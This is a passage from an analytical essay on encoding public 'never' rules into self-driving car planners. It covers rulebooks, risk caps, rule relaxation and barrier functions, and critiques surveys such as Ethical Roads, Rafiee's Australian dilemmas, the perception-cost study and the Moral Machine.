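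When each rule has a finite number of levels, a strict priority ranking can be written as a weighted sum with widely spaced weights, so the contrast between priorities and weights largely disappears. In one of their examples, a car meets a broken-down vehicle. Its priorities, in order, are avoiding a collision (scored 0 or 1), making progress (0 to 6) and staying in lane (0 to 3), with lower scores being better. Weights of 32, 4 and 1 reproduce this ranking exactly. A collision adds 32, more than the 27 from the worst progress and lane-keeping scores combined, and each level of lost progress adds 4, more than the worst lane-keeping score of 3. The best path, with scores (0, 1, 1), totals 5, and the one that collides, with scores (1, 4, 0), totals 48. Without the levels, no single score can represent the ranking in general. Whoever sets the boundaries between levels decides which differences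 in safety the planner ignores.

A full ranking also requires someone to settle every pair of rules, and the public may agree on only some of them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, allow for gaps. They worked at nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars. In their system a rule r is a function that measures how badly a possible course of events breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules in which some outrank others, some share a rank, and some pairs have no ranking at all. Course x is at least as good as course y if:

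for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important rule. If the rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other, this condition is the same as lexical priority.

Suppose the rulebook for the car behind the cyclist ranks both "keep clear of the cyclist" and "stay behind the line" above "avoid delay", but does not rank the first two against each other. Following the cyclist is then better than either squeezing past or crossing the line, because its only fault is delay and each alternative does worse on a higher-ranked rule. Squeezing past and crossing the line remain incomparable, so the rulebook would not determine which to choose if the car could no longer follow.

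A rulebook suits survey results well because it can record the rankings that people agree on and leave out the rest. Censi and colleagues wanted national regulations, written after an informed public debate, to settle the rankings that concern safety and liability. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Because a planner still has to pick one path, the developers in their scheme complete the ranking, so a manufacturer decides whatever the public left open.

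How collisions are ranked can change which vehicle the car hits. In one test, two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down and so hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed.

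How to measure a violation is also a moral choice. If a speeding rule scores 0 below the limit and 1 above it, then once the car has to exceed the limit slightly, exceeding it by a lot adds no penalty. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car speeds, or to multiply that time by the excess speed.

### Capping the chance of harm

Engineers call a limit on estimated risk a chance constraint:

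P(collision | u) ≤ α

A chance constraint keeps the probability of collision at or below α, the highest level the designer will accept, so it permits a breach in some unlikely cases. A robust constraint must hold for every position that another vehicle could occupy. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses chance constraints. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) criticises planners that follow a strict "no-collision" rule. Human drivers tolerate small risks, and a planner that allows none may find no path and stop.

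A cap on collision probability applies equally to a scraped bumper and a cyclist's death. To account for severity, a designer can instead cap expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each collision by its severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that if severity is constant, expected harm reduces to the probability of a collision.

### A turn at a junction

Suppose a survey finds that people want a vehicle to "never take risks to save time", and an engineer has to apply this to a car turning out of a side road. The figures below are invented. The last column counts one collision as 100,000 seconds of delay.

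| Option | Delay | Collision risk | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a long gap | 20 s | 0.0000001 | 20.01 s |
| Take a 6-second gap | 5 s | 0.000002 | 5.2 s |
| Take a 4-second gap | 0 s | 0.00005 | 5.0 s |

A weighted sum takes the 4-second gap, the most dangerous option. Over ten million such turns, the expected number of collisions is 500 with the 4-second gap, 20 with the 6-second gap and 1 with waiting. One reason for this choice is that the sum counts a collision as 100,000 seconds, which is less than 28 hours and very little for a collision. At 105,000 seconds the car would take the 6-second gap. To make it wait, the designer would have to count a collision as about 7.9 million seconds, or three months. So a weighted sum can produce cautious driving, but only if someone is willing to say how many seconds a collision should count as.

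A risk cap of 0.00001 rules out the 4-second gap, no matter how much weight the car gives to saving time. The car takes the 6-second gap because it is faster than waiting, and accepts twenty times the risk of waiting to save 15 seconds. Most people may have this behavior in mind, but it isn't what they said.

Lexical priority for safety follows the words more closely, and the car waits. But the planner repeats the comparison while the car waits, and a slightly safer gap may always be coming, so the car might never leave the side road. If the designer treats all risks up to 0.00001 as equal, the car takes the 6-second gap, as it did under the cap. The two methods still differ when every option's risk is above 0.00001, because lexical priority picks the least dangerous option, whereas the cap allows none.

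A rule of zero risk leaves no option, because even waiting carries a risk of one in ten million.

### When no action is allowed

Infeasibility is a practical problem as well as a moral one. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes how a controller of this general type has no command to send when its optimization problem has no solution, so another controller has to take over. A moving car can't do nothing, because keeping the wheel and pedals where they are is also a choice.

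When the cyclist from the earlier example falls, an oncoming car is level with her and a lorry is close behind, so every option the self-driving car has endangers someone. Engineers have several remedies, which lead to different behaviour in this case.

When the planner cannot satisfy every rule, one option is to relax the least important rules first. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a ranking that puts comfort at the bottom, lane-keeping and the speed limit together in the middle, and collision avoidance at the top. The planner first tries to satisfy all the rules. If it can't, it relaxes comfort alone, then lane-keeping and the speed limit with comfort restored, then all three. It relaxes collision avoidance only if these attempts fail. Each relaxed rule i adds pᵢδᵢ² to the cost, where δᵢ is the amount by which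 the planner relaxes the rule and pᵢ is the rule's weight.

With N ranks, the planner has to try 2ᴺ combinations in the worst case, although *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) offers a method that solves only two problems however many ranks there are. Computing time is the smaller concern in the case of the fallen cyclist. Giving up comfort and lane-keeping doesn't help, so the planner reaches the collision rule, which covers the cyclist, the oncoming driver and the lorry driver alike. It then has to minimise a cost function again. Unless someone has also ranked these people's safety, the ranking doesn't determine whom to protect, which is what people would most want it to do.

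Minimum-violation planning minimises how much a car breaks the rules. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) consider only paths that reach the goal, select those that break the safety rules least, and then choose the fastest of these. Censi and colleagues go further and drop the concept of infeasibility. In their view, a car may face only catastrophic options and must still choose the least catastrophic. This kind of planner can always produce a plan, but it requires a measure of how bad each breach is, including breaches that the public thought it had ruled out.

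Halder and colleagues use a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, only as a last resort. An ordinary planner first searches for a path that satisfies every rule, and a second program may try to repair a path that fails. If neither succeeds, a minimum-violation planner proposes the least bad path. Because this path breaks rules deliberately, the researchers want a safety operator or an automated check to approve it. Without approval, the car performs the fail-safe manoeuvre, which at least avoids a collision. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a simpler planner that sorts paths into levels of validity and uses the best level available.

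No fallback helps if every manoeuvre ends in a collision, so the car has to act before it reaches that point. Xiao and colleagues use control barrier functions for this. Let b be the distance the car still has in hand beyond its required gap. In the simplest case, the planner may only use commands that satisfy:

db/dt ≥ −kb

If k is 0.5 per second, a car 10 metres from the limit may approach it at up to 5 metres per second, and a car 2 metres away at only 1. The car slows as it approaches the limit and never crosses it. This guarantee holds only while the brakes can slow the car as quickly as required, and Xiao and colleagues note that limits on the car's controls are a common reason the problem becomes infeasible. Survey answers about what a car must never hit therefore also partly determine how fast it may drive when nothing is wrong.

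### Whether a rule that gives way is still a "never"

A survey respondent who says "never" may mean that no benefit could justify the act, or that the car must not do it even when every alternative is as bad or worse. No planner can always satisfy the second meaning, but a planner can satisfy the first by relaxing the rule only when no compliant option exists. It then never breaks the rule to save time or improve comfort, and it seems unfair to complain that the car broke a rule it could not keep.

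Whether a compliant option exists depends on the other constraints. In Halder and colleagues' example, making progress outranks staying in lane, so a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle sensibly leaves its lane. But if a designer also ranked progress above a safety margin, the car would give up the margin to avoid delay, which the hard constraint was meant to prevent, and the software would record this as an unavoidable conflict between rules. Reyes Castro and colleagues' planner may have the same problem, because it puts reaching its goal ahead of the safety rules.

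A constraint that can be relaxed should be called a "never" only if it gives way to other serious prohibitions and not to things the passenger merely wants. A regulator could check this by reading the list. In Xiao and colleagues' formulas, the constraints the planner never relaxes are the vehicle's own limits, such as its maximum acceleration. The planner can relax even the rule against collisions, though only as a last step.

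### From a forbidden act to a probability

Uncertain perception weakens a "never" rule even when none of the rules conflict. Suppose the car estimates the distance between its wheels and the line with an error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Under that distribution an error of any size is possible, so wherever the car drives, there is some chance that it is already over the line. If the ban on crossing the line allows no chance of crossing, it forbids every position on the road.

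The engineer has to forbid crossing above some probability α instead. For a normal error this gives a simple margin:

estimated distance ≥ z × 10 cm

where z is larger for smaller α. The car must stay 23 centimetres from the line if α is 1 in 100, 31 centimetres if it is 1 in 1,000, and 48 centimetres if it is 1 in a million. In the cyclist example, the strictest of these margins uses up two-fifths of the 1.2 metres that the car has to spare, on the side where the cyclist is not. More certainty about the line means less room for her.

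Survey respondents who said that a car must never cross the line, or never risk a life to save time, did not specify the probability cap α or what it should apply to. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of hitting any obstacle at each moment in time. If a planner checks ten moments a second, a cap of 1 in 100,000 at each moment could allow a risk of up to 1 in 2,000 over a five-second manoeuvre. *U-OBCA* (2026) sets a separate limit for each obstacle, so a car passing ten pedestrians could run up to ten times the risk of a car passing one. If a law applied the same number per trip or per year, the car's behaviour would be different again.

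Errors in the planner's estimate also change the effective cap. If collisions are ten times as likely as the planner calculates, a cap of 1 in 100,000 allows a risk of 1 in 10,000. Some methods deliberately overestimate the probability of a collision, which is safer but forbids some actions that the chosen cap would allow. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* builds on a method that is guaranteed to overestimate it. To be 95% confident from road tests that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 comparable manoeuvres without a collision.

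## Opinion surveys and workshops that look for red lines

Researchers can ask people directly what a self-driving vehicle should never do. In 2021, Nick Reed and his co-authors called for public input but did not explain how to collect it. Reed made a first attempt in Britain in 2022 with Ethical Roads, a project he ran with partners in transport research, public engagement and software. He wanted to find ethical red lines and use them as the starting point for an ethical goal function.

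He narrowed the topic to one vehicle by asking participants to imagine that their council had introduced small self-driving buses a year earlier. Each bus carries up to 12 passengers at up to 25 mph, with no driver on board. The buses have passed a government certification scheme, and the operator guarantees that no journey will be delayed by more than five minutes, with refunds if one is. These details may well have affected the answers, because passengers who can be delayed by only five minutes give up very little by insisting that the bus never take a risk to save time.

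### Thirty statements about a bus

The survey ran online from 10 November to 1 December 2022. Reed recruited most respondents through Facebook and a few through LinkedIn, and offered them a prize draw. Respondents rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). More than 2,000 people took part, according to the report's summary, but the analysis uses the 1,502 responses that remained after data cleaning.

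| Statement (shortened) | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The bus may take more risks, such as pulling out into a smaller gap, to catch up time | 3.39 |
| In an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, it should protect its passengers first, even at others' expense | 5.23 |
| It should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian who steps out, even if passengers might be injured | 6.96 |
| It should break the rules of the road to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
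| It should not break the rules of the road to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| The operator must share crash data with government investigators | 8.94 |

The two statements about rules, both involving a bus crossing double white lines, are the most useful to an engineer. In one, the bus would cross to overtake a cyclist riding at 14 mph, which is too fast for the Highway Code's exception for slow bicycles. In the other, it would swerve across to avoid a pedestrian. On average, respondents opposed crossing to keep traffic flowing and supported it to avoid the pedestrian. Reed concludes that rule compliance depends on context, but the answers suggest a more definite ranking that a planner could enforce, with avoiding a collision first, obeying the law second and saving time third.

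The means don't show whether the same people held both views. The statement about the pedestrian also doesn't mention whether there was oncoming traffic, so people could agree with it without accepting a risk to an oncoming driver.

It is also hard to tell from a mean rating how many respondents would rule a behaviour out entirely. The low mean of 3.39 for taking risks to catch up time supports one of the red lines, but no point on the scale received more than 29% of the answers, so at most 29% of respondents completely disagreed. Some of those who chose 1 or 2 may have meant "never" but avoided the end of the scale, while others may have meant "rarely". An engineer would treat these answers differently, because only "never" calls for a hard constraint.

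The middle of the scale is just as ambiguous. A quarter of respondents gave a 5 to the statement about protecting passengers first, while 14.6% chose the two lowest ratings and 13.7% the two highest. A 5 could mean that everyone deserves equal protection, that the answer depends on the crash, or that the respondent didn't know.

Respondents chose to answer a Facebook post, so the survey is better for comparing statements than for estimating national opinion. Some answers also varied with age. For example, trust in technology companies to produce safe buses averaged 6.65 among people aged 18 to 24 and 4.12 among those aged 55 to 64, so a sample with a different mix of ages would have given a different average.

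### From ratings to priorities

Reed also wanted to know which values mattered most to people. He chose eight factors: mobility, legality, trust, safety of passengers, safety of others, cost, fairness and urban design. The researchers then decided whether agreement with each statement counted for or against each factor. They linked 28 of the 30 statements to at least one factor and calculated:

factor score = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢrᵢ

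Here n is the number of statements linked to the factor, rᵢ is the rating of statement i, and sᵢ is +1 or −1. For example, the statement about emergency action for a pedestrian adds its rating to "safety of others" and subtracts it from "safety of passengers". Scores can range from −10 to +10. Trust scored highest and cost scored lowest.

The method is flawed because a factor's rank depends partly on how many positive and negative statements the researchers wrote for it. A respondent who gives every statement a 5 has expressed no preference, but scores (5 + 5 + 5 − 5)/4 = 2.5 on a factor with three positive statements and one negative, and −2.5 on a factor with one positive and three negative. Also, someone who completely disagrees with a negative statement contributes 0 to the factor, when they should raise its score. Subtracting 5 from every rating before applying the signs would have solved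 both problems.

This correction would still leave a problem with legality, because a single score can't represent the view that a rule should give way to safety but not to convenience. If the score came only from the two statements about double white lines, with the first counting for legality and the second against, it would be (7.68 − 7.32)/2 = 0.18. That looks like indifference, but respondents had fairly strong views about when the bus should obey the rule. Reed was surprised that legality scored low and attributed this to the statements about avoiding collisions and making way for emergency vehicles.

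Even a correct trust score would be of little use to a planner. Reed's trust factor combines opinions about the vehicle's behaviour, its manufacturer, the government and passenger security. These opinions are good reasons to regulate the companies involved, but they do not help a planner choose between two gaps in traffic. The scores also do not show how much weight to give, say, a second of delay relative to a small risk of injury, which a weighted goal function needs.

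### Two workshops and an apparent contradiction

Reed's partners then held two three-hour workshops in London. Eight people came to the first and seven to the second, and another nine had accepted but did not come. Fifteen people are far too few to estimate how common an opinion is. Workshops are better for learning why people hold an opinion and what they think a question means.

In the scenario for the first exercise, participants were on their way to the theatre when their bus got stuck at a busy junction. The bus was programmed to take more risks to stay on time, and it slowly edged into oncoming traffic. Both groups disliked taking risks to keep to a schedule. But several participants pointed out that the bus might never leave the junction if it didn't edge out, and one recalled a human driver doing the same thing the day before. For one participant, the word "slowly" made the risk acceptable.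 People can evidently oppose "taking risks to save time" in general while accepting a particular manoeuvre that does so.

In the second exercise, a crowded bus braked hard for an elderly pedestrian, throwing its passengers off balance. When the facilitators replaced the pedestrian with a dog, some participants still wanted the bus to brake and others put the passengers first. The facilitators then added a moped following too closely. One participant would have put the moped rider at risk to save the dog, because the rider was breaking the law. Another called people who behave illegally "fair game" for an accident. A participant in the other workshop wanted the bus to protect everyone, "even stupid people who are crossing the road".

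Reed reports a conflict between the workshops and the survey. Workshop participants strongly asserted that the bus must obey the rules of the road, whereas survey respondents wanted the bus to break them to avoid a collision. The workshop participants gave legality an average rank of 3.27 out of eight, behind only safety of others (2.93) and trust (3.00).

Much of this conflict is only apparent, because the junction exercise was about saving time, and survey respondents also opposed breaking rules for that. Reed describes no exercise in which participants were asked whether the bus could break a traffic rule to avoid hitting someone. The individual rankings Reed published show that nine of the fifteen participants placed the safety of other road users above legality, so those nine could consistently want the bus to cross a white line to save a pedestrian. One participant who thought the bus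 should not break the law immediately thought of an exception, a traffic light stuck on red.

The disagreement over ambulances is harder to dismiss. Most participants in the second workshop said the bus should not move into a crossing on a red light to let an ambulance pass. Survey respondents tended to say it should, and a small majority of respondents to the Law Commission's consultation said yes in a similar case, mounting the pavement at low speed. Yet one of the study's key results is that vehicles should obey the rules by default, even if breaking them would help an emergency vehicle. On this point Reed seems to have given more weight to the seven workshop participants than to the survey. Discussion may have led the seven to a more considered view, but a group that small could also have followed one persuasive member.

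How people feel about self-driving vehicles is a separate question from how they think the vehicles should drive. At the start and end of each workshop, participants rated from 1 to 10 how convinced they were that self-driving services would benefit them and their community. The mean in the first workshop was 5.88 both times, although one person went from 5 to 8 and another from 4 to 2. In the second workshop, the mean rose from 6.71 to 7.29. A person can look forward to a self-driving bus and still want it to stop at every red light, or refuse to board one without objecting to how it drives. Polls about comfort with driverless cars therefore can't determine what a car should be forbidden to do.

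### Five red lines, and what a planner could do with them

Reed published five red lines. They apply to quite different things.

| Red line | What it applies to | Use as a constraint on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles should improve road safety | A fleet's record over months or years | None directly, because no single manoeuvre can satisfy or breach it |
| They should operate within a clear legal framework | Legislators and regulators | None until someone writes the rules |
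| They should not take risks to save time or reduce cost | The planner for time, mainly the operator for cost | A cap on risk, or priority for safety over delay |
| They should protect all road users equally | The goal function, and possibly the planner's constraints | Equal weights for injuries, or limits on each person's risk |
| Data sharing with reasonable parties is acceptable if it is transparent and lawful | Companies, insurers and the police | None |

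Only the red lines on risk and equal protection restrict manoeuvres, and both need a lot of interpretation. A planner can't drive with zero risk, as the junction example in the previous section showed, so someone has to choose how much risk it may take when nobody is in a hurry. The half of the rule about cost came mainly from a discussion of ticket prices. Participants rejected a cheaper bus with lower safety standards, and one feared a two-tier system in which poorer people ride in less safe vehicles. A regulator could address this by setting a minimum safety standard for every operator.

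When a self-driving car passes between a cyclist and an oncoming vehicle, equal protection could mean at least three things. The car could leave equal space on each side. It could give every injury equal weight, which would usually move it away from the cyclist because she is easier to hurt. Or it could give both people the same chance of injury, even if another position would injure fewer people overall. Reed probably did not mean equal space, because his definition of fairness includes the example of leaving more space for pedestrians than for vehicles. But designing a planner would require knowing which of the other two he meant, and participants who thought lawbreakers deserved less protection would reject both.

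The wording of the red lines also changed between the workshops and the final list. In the account of the first exercise, the legal red line included obeying the rules of the road in all circumstances, which a planner could treat as a hard constraint. The final version requires only a clear legal framework. The red line on safety became stricter. Some workshop participants would have accepted a bus no more dangerous than existing vehicles, but the final list requires it to be safer. Nobody could give a number when the facilitators asked how many deaths and serious injuries would be acceptable.

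Reed set no numerical threshold for "broad agreement". He describes the red lines as the researchers' interpretation of where people broadly agreed, and the ratings make the choice look somewhat arbitrary. Taking risks to make up time scored 1.61 points below the midpoint of the scale and became a red line. Breaking the rules to avoid a collision scored 2.32 points above the midpoint, a stronger average opinion, but did not become a principle of any kind. The workshops gave extra support to the red line on risk, which may justify the difference, but another research team could have drawn up a different list from the same answers. The funder's announcement of Reed's findings lists only four red lines, leaving out the one on data sharing.

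Reed, a leading supporter of the idea, acknowledges that this is far from a goal function. He concludes that on many topics opinions differ too much for people to agree on a mathematical description of how vehicles should behave. However, a list of prohibitions requires less agreement than a full set of weights.

Reed asked Humanising Autonomy, a project partner that develops software for predicting pedestrian behaviour, to comment on how the red lines might fit into real software. The company agrees that opaque neural networks are hard to justify in safety-critical uses, warns against over-regulation and wants ethical requirements to apply to each component as well as the finished vehicle. It does not explain how to turn any of the red lines into code. It spends much of the commentary promoting its own method, which it claims predicts whether a pedestrian will cross with 90% accuracy up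 to four seconds ahead and 99% up to one second ahead. Even if these figures are right, the red line on risk would be difficult to enforce, because a planner cannot reliably keep the chance of a collision below one in 100,000 if it relies on a single prediction that is wrong one time in ten.

### Six dilemmas and a random choice

*People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles* reports an Australian survey by Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues about crashes instead of general principles. Between August and October 2021, 516 people chose the most acceptable outcome in each of six dilemmas. The researchers explained the legal position in every case and included an unusual option, the Objective Decision System, in which the car would choose among the possible outcomes at random, with equal chances.

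Random choice was the most popular option in five of the six dilemmas. The researchers then removed the people who had chosen it and looked for preferences among the rest. In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee later turned survey answers into a policy for programming cars, apparently using the same survey, since the six scenarios and the survey platform match. The table compares the answers with his policy. The percentages for random choice are calculated from the number of respondents left after the researchers removed those who chose it.

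| Who is at risk | Chose random | Preference among the rest | Outcome under Rafiee's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger or one bystander | 55% | 66.5% would sacrifice the passenger | The passenger dies |
| Five people crossing illegally or one cyclist | 54% | 58.2% would hit the pedestrians | The car hits one or more pedestrians |
| The passenger, a motorcyclist without a helmet, or one with a helmet who would survive | 37% | 67% would injure the rider with the helmet | The rider with the helmet is badly hurt |
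| A careless pedestrian or a careless motorcyclist behind | 47% | 83.2% would brake for the pedestrian | The motorcyclist dies |
| Five people crossing legally or five passengers | 56% | No significant preference | The passengers risk death |
| One person crossing legally or three passengers | 58% | No significant preference | The three passengers die |

Under Rafiee's policy, the car should choose injury over death. If every option is fatal, it should direct harm towards whoever created the danger and try to spare people who acted lawfully. It should also avoid actively killing anyone. The car chooses at random only when these principles don't produce an answer or it lacks the time or technology to apply them.

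The policy reverses the priorities of many respondents. In the last two dilemmas, more than half wanted a random choice and the rest showed no significant preference, but the policy still specifies who dies. In the last one, it sacrifices three passengers to save one pedestrian. Rafiee may have good moral reasons for protecting someone crossing legally, especially from a malfunctioning car, but those reasons don't come from the survey. It seems misleading to describe these outcomes as grounded in Australians' preferences.

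It is also unclear why people chose the random option. They may have thought a lottery was fair or been unwilling to decide who should die. In the first dilemma, 62.4% of people with a high-school education chose this option, compared with 40% of those with a postgraduate degree. Rafiee and colleagues suggest that people with more education may be more comfortable reasoning about such topics. If so, at least some of the support for random choice came from uncertainty, and a rule requiring cars to choose at random would misrepresent those answers.

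Rafiee and colleagues conclude that Australians put lawful behaviour ahead of saving the greater number of people. But their respondents had just read explanations of who was legally at fault, so some may have been deferring to the law instead of expressing their own view. The clearest prohibition in the study came from the researchers, who excluded choices based on age, sex, fitness or social status before the survey began because they considered such distinctions discriminatory.

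The preference for injuring the motorcyclist with the helmet, much like the choice Goodall warned about, shows why someone might want to override a popular answer. Respondents judged a single crash, in which a broken bone is plainly better than a death, but a rule would apply to every crash and give riders who knew about it a reason not to wear helmets.

### Asking the public what a car should see

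In *What Should AI See?*, a study led from Germany, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) applied public opinion to an earlier stage of the software. They asked people how serious different mistakes in perception would be. A neural network may estimate a 51% chance that part of a camera image shows road and a 49% chance that it shows a person. Software normally picks the more likely label, here "road". This treats missing a person as no worse than detecting one who isn't there.

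A cost-based rule can treat the two mistakes differently. If p is the probability that the image shows a person, M is the cost of missing a person and F is the cost of a false alarm, then the expected cost of the label "road" is pM, and that of "person" is (1 − p)F. The software should therefore choose "person" when:

p > F/(F + M)

The threshold is 50% if missing a person and raising a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if missing a person is 99 times as bad.

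Chan and colleagues asked 520 people to rate the severity of confusions among six broad categories, including people, drivable surfaces and moving objects such as cars. Respondents looked at photographs of European streets and moved sliders between 1 and 1,000,000, where 1 meant no worse than mistaking a car for a bus. The researchers assigned some respondents to answer as passengers and others as people outside the car. They collected 5,045 answers between June 2019 and November 2020.

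On average, people who took the outside perspective rated mistaking a person for a drivable surface as about 320,000 times as serious as the reference mistake, while those who took the passenger's perspective rated it about 55,000 times as serious. Despite the higher rating, the system based on the outside perspective's ratings missed more people than the one based on the passenger's.

| Source of the costs | People missed within braking distance at 50 km/h | People missed within braking distance at 30 km/h |
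|---|---|---|
| Passenger's perspective | 534 | 77 |
| Outside perspective | 607 | 82 |
| Men | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 599 | 81 |
| Standard rule | 745 | 90 |

Similarly, women rated missing a person as more serious than men did, but their costs led to more missed people. This happened because the outsiders and the women also gave higher costs to mistaking other things for people, and only the ratio between the costs affects the decision. Suppose one group sets M at 10,000 and F at 100, while another sets M at 100,000 and F at 10,000. The second group considers a missed person ten times as serious, but its system misses more people because its threshold is about 9%, compared with about 1% for the first group.

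The system detected people better with every group's costs than with the standard rule, so the public's answers made it more cautious. They also led to more false alarms. With the standard rule, 88.2% of the image area labelled as human was actually human, and with the passengers' costs this fell to 85.0%. A car that detects too many people who aren't there will brake for no reason. The test used still photographs and a single camera-based network, whereas real vehicles often combine several kinds of sensor. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor reject using the costs in a real vehicle.

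Respondents rated the survey's difficulty at 3.04 out of 5, where 3 meant "challenging", and some asked for a simpler scale such as school grades. A scale from 1 to 10 would have been easier to use, but this kind of network changes its output gradually only when costs vary over several orders of magnitude. Researchers would have had to convert the grades into costs, and their choice of conversion would have determined much of the car's input.

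Surveys should probably ask people about the consequences rather than the numbers. Chan and colleagues' respondents could have compared a system that failed to detect more people with one that braked needlessly more often. Reed proposes something similar for driving behaviour. Participants would watch a simulated vehicle pull out into traffic, and if one of them judged the gap safe, the next would see a smaller one, until the researchers found the gap that best suited the community. The planner could then enforce that gap. However, people watching a simulation cannot tell whether a gap that looks tight carries a one in 100,000 or a one in a million chance of a collision.

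## Dilemma and risk experiments

Researchers can test how much an answer depends on the way a question is asked by randomly assigning people different versions and comparing their answers. This matters for prohibitions because a planner would apply a "never" on every street, even though the people who supported it answered only one version of the question.

### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys run in 2015 with 1,928 people in the United States, each paid 25 cents. In the main scenario, a self-driving car is about to kill several pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its passenger.

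| Study | People | What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether it is more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Whether the car should sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy a car that protects its passengers, or one that minimises deaths, with a relative on board | Medians of 50 and 19 out of 100 |
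| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points to give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people, for morality and as a purchase | Medians of 50 and 33 |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce the sacrifice | Average below the midpoint in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car without such a law, or with one | Medians of 59 and 21 out of 100 |

Participants praised cars that minimise deaths but did not want to own one. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted to make an exception for their own. The researchers also fear that a law requiring such cars could put buyers off, and that the deaths caused by keeping human drivers on the road could then outnumber the lives saved by the rule. This argument relies on what people in 2015 said they would buy,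 and the researchers warned that attitudes might change. It also applies less directly to robotaxis, whose passengers do not buy the software.

Each survey question would lead to a different rule. Participants favoured minimising deaths when asked what was moral, protecting the passenger when asked what they would buy, and leaving the matter unregulated when asked about the law. The moral answers don't support a hard constraint favouring either passengers or pedestrians. Approval of sacrificing the passenger rose with the number of pedestrians saved and became strong at about five, so participants were weighing lives against one another. Most people's judgement conflicts with "never sacrifice the passenger" when ten lives are at stake and with "always protect pedestrians first" when only one is.

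### The Moral Machine

The three researchers then joined a larger team to build the Moral Machine, an online game. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from users in 233 countries and territories. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, a self-driving car has to kill one of two groups, and the user clicks on the outcome they prefer. The groups can differ in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and in whether they are crossing legally. The car may also have to swerve to spare one of them.

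The researchers measured how much each feature changed a group's chance of survival. For age, the calculation is:

effect of age = Σ_z p(z) [P(spared | young, z) − P(spared | elderly, z)]

Here z is a combination of all the other features and p(z) is how often it occurs. The effect of age was 0.49. Since one group survives each dilemma, this means users spared the young in about 75% of cases and the elderly in about 25%. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. Users had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high status.

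Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern, where users also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. They standardised the scores before grouping the countries, so the clusters show relative preferences. Japanese users' relatively weak preference for the young does not mean that they would rather spare the elderly.

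Users chose to take part, so the sample does not represent any country's population. Awad and colleagues defend the data by showing that the responses match known differences between societies. For example, the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its moral preferences tended to differ (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). Users in countries with greater economic inequality also had a stronger preference for saving people of high status (a correlation of 0.41). This suggests that the game measures something real, but it gives little reason to program cars to follow the results.

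The dilemmas assume that the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic. They do not think policymakers must follow the results, and they note that the preference for sparing the young conflicts with a German ethics commission's rule against distinguishing between people by personal features. But they warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

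### What a forced choice cannot record

The Moral Machine is a forced-choice experiment in which users must pick one of two deaths. Most studies of this kind also force a choice, as Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues noted in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019). A respondent who believes that a car must never choose between people by age cannot express this, because she has to pick someone and the researchers record her answer as a preference.

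The table shows what could happen with 100 invented respondents and a choice between a young person and an elderly one.

| What the 100 people believe | Whom they spare when forced | Measured effect of age |
|---|---|---|
| All think a car must ignore age, but 75 lean towards the young | 75 the young, 25 the elderly | 0.50 |
| 75 want cars to favour the young, and 25 the elderly | 75 the young, 25 the elderly | 0.50 |
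| All think a car must ignore age, and they choose at random | 50 the young, 50 the elderly | 0 |
| 50 want cars to favour the young, and 50 the elderly | 50 the young, 50 the elderly | 0 |

Even if every respondent wants cars to ignore age, an experiment can show an age effect as large as the one in the Moral Machine, or none at all. So a large effect does not justify a rule that favours the young, since everyone who produced it might oppose such a rule. An effect of zero does not justify letting manufacturers use age either, since the respondents might all want to prohibit it.

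A planner that gives age a weight of zero would at first make the same choice as one that is banned from scoring people by age. But if the next survey found a small effect of age, the weight would change and age would enter the score, which a ban would prevent.

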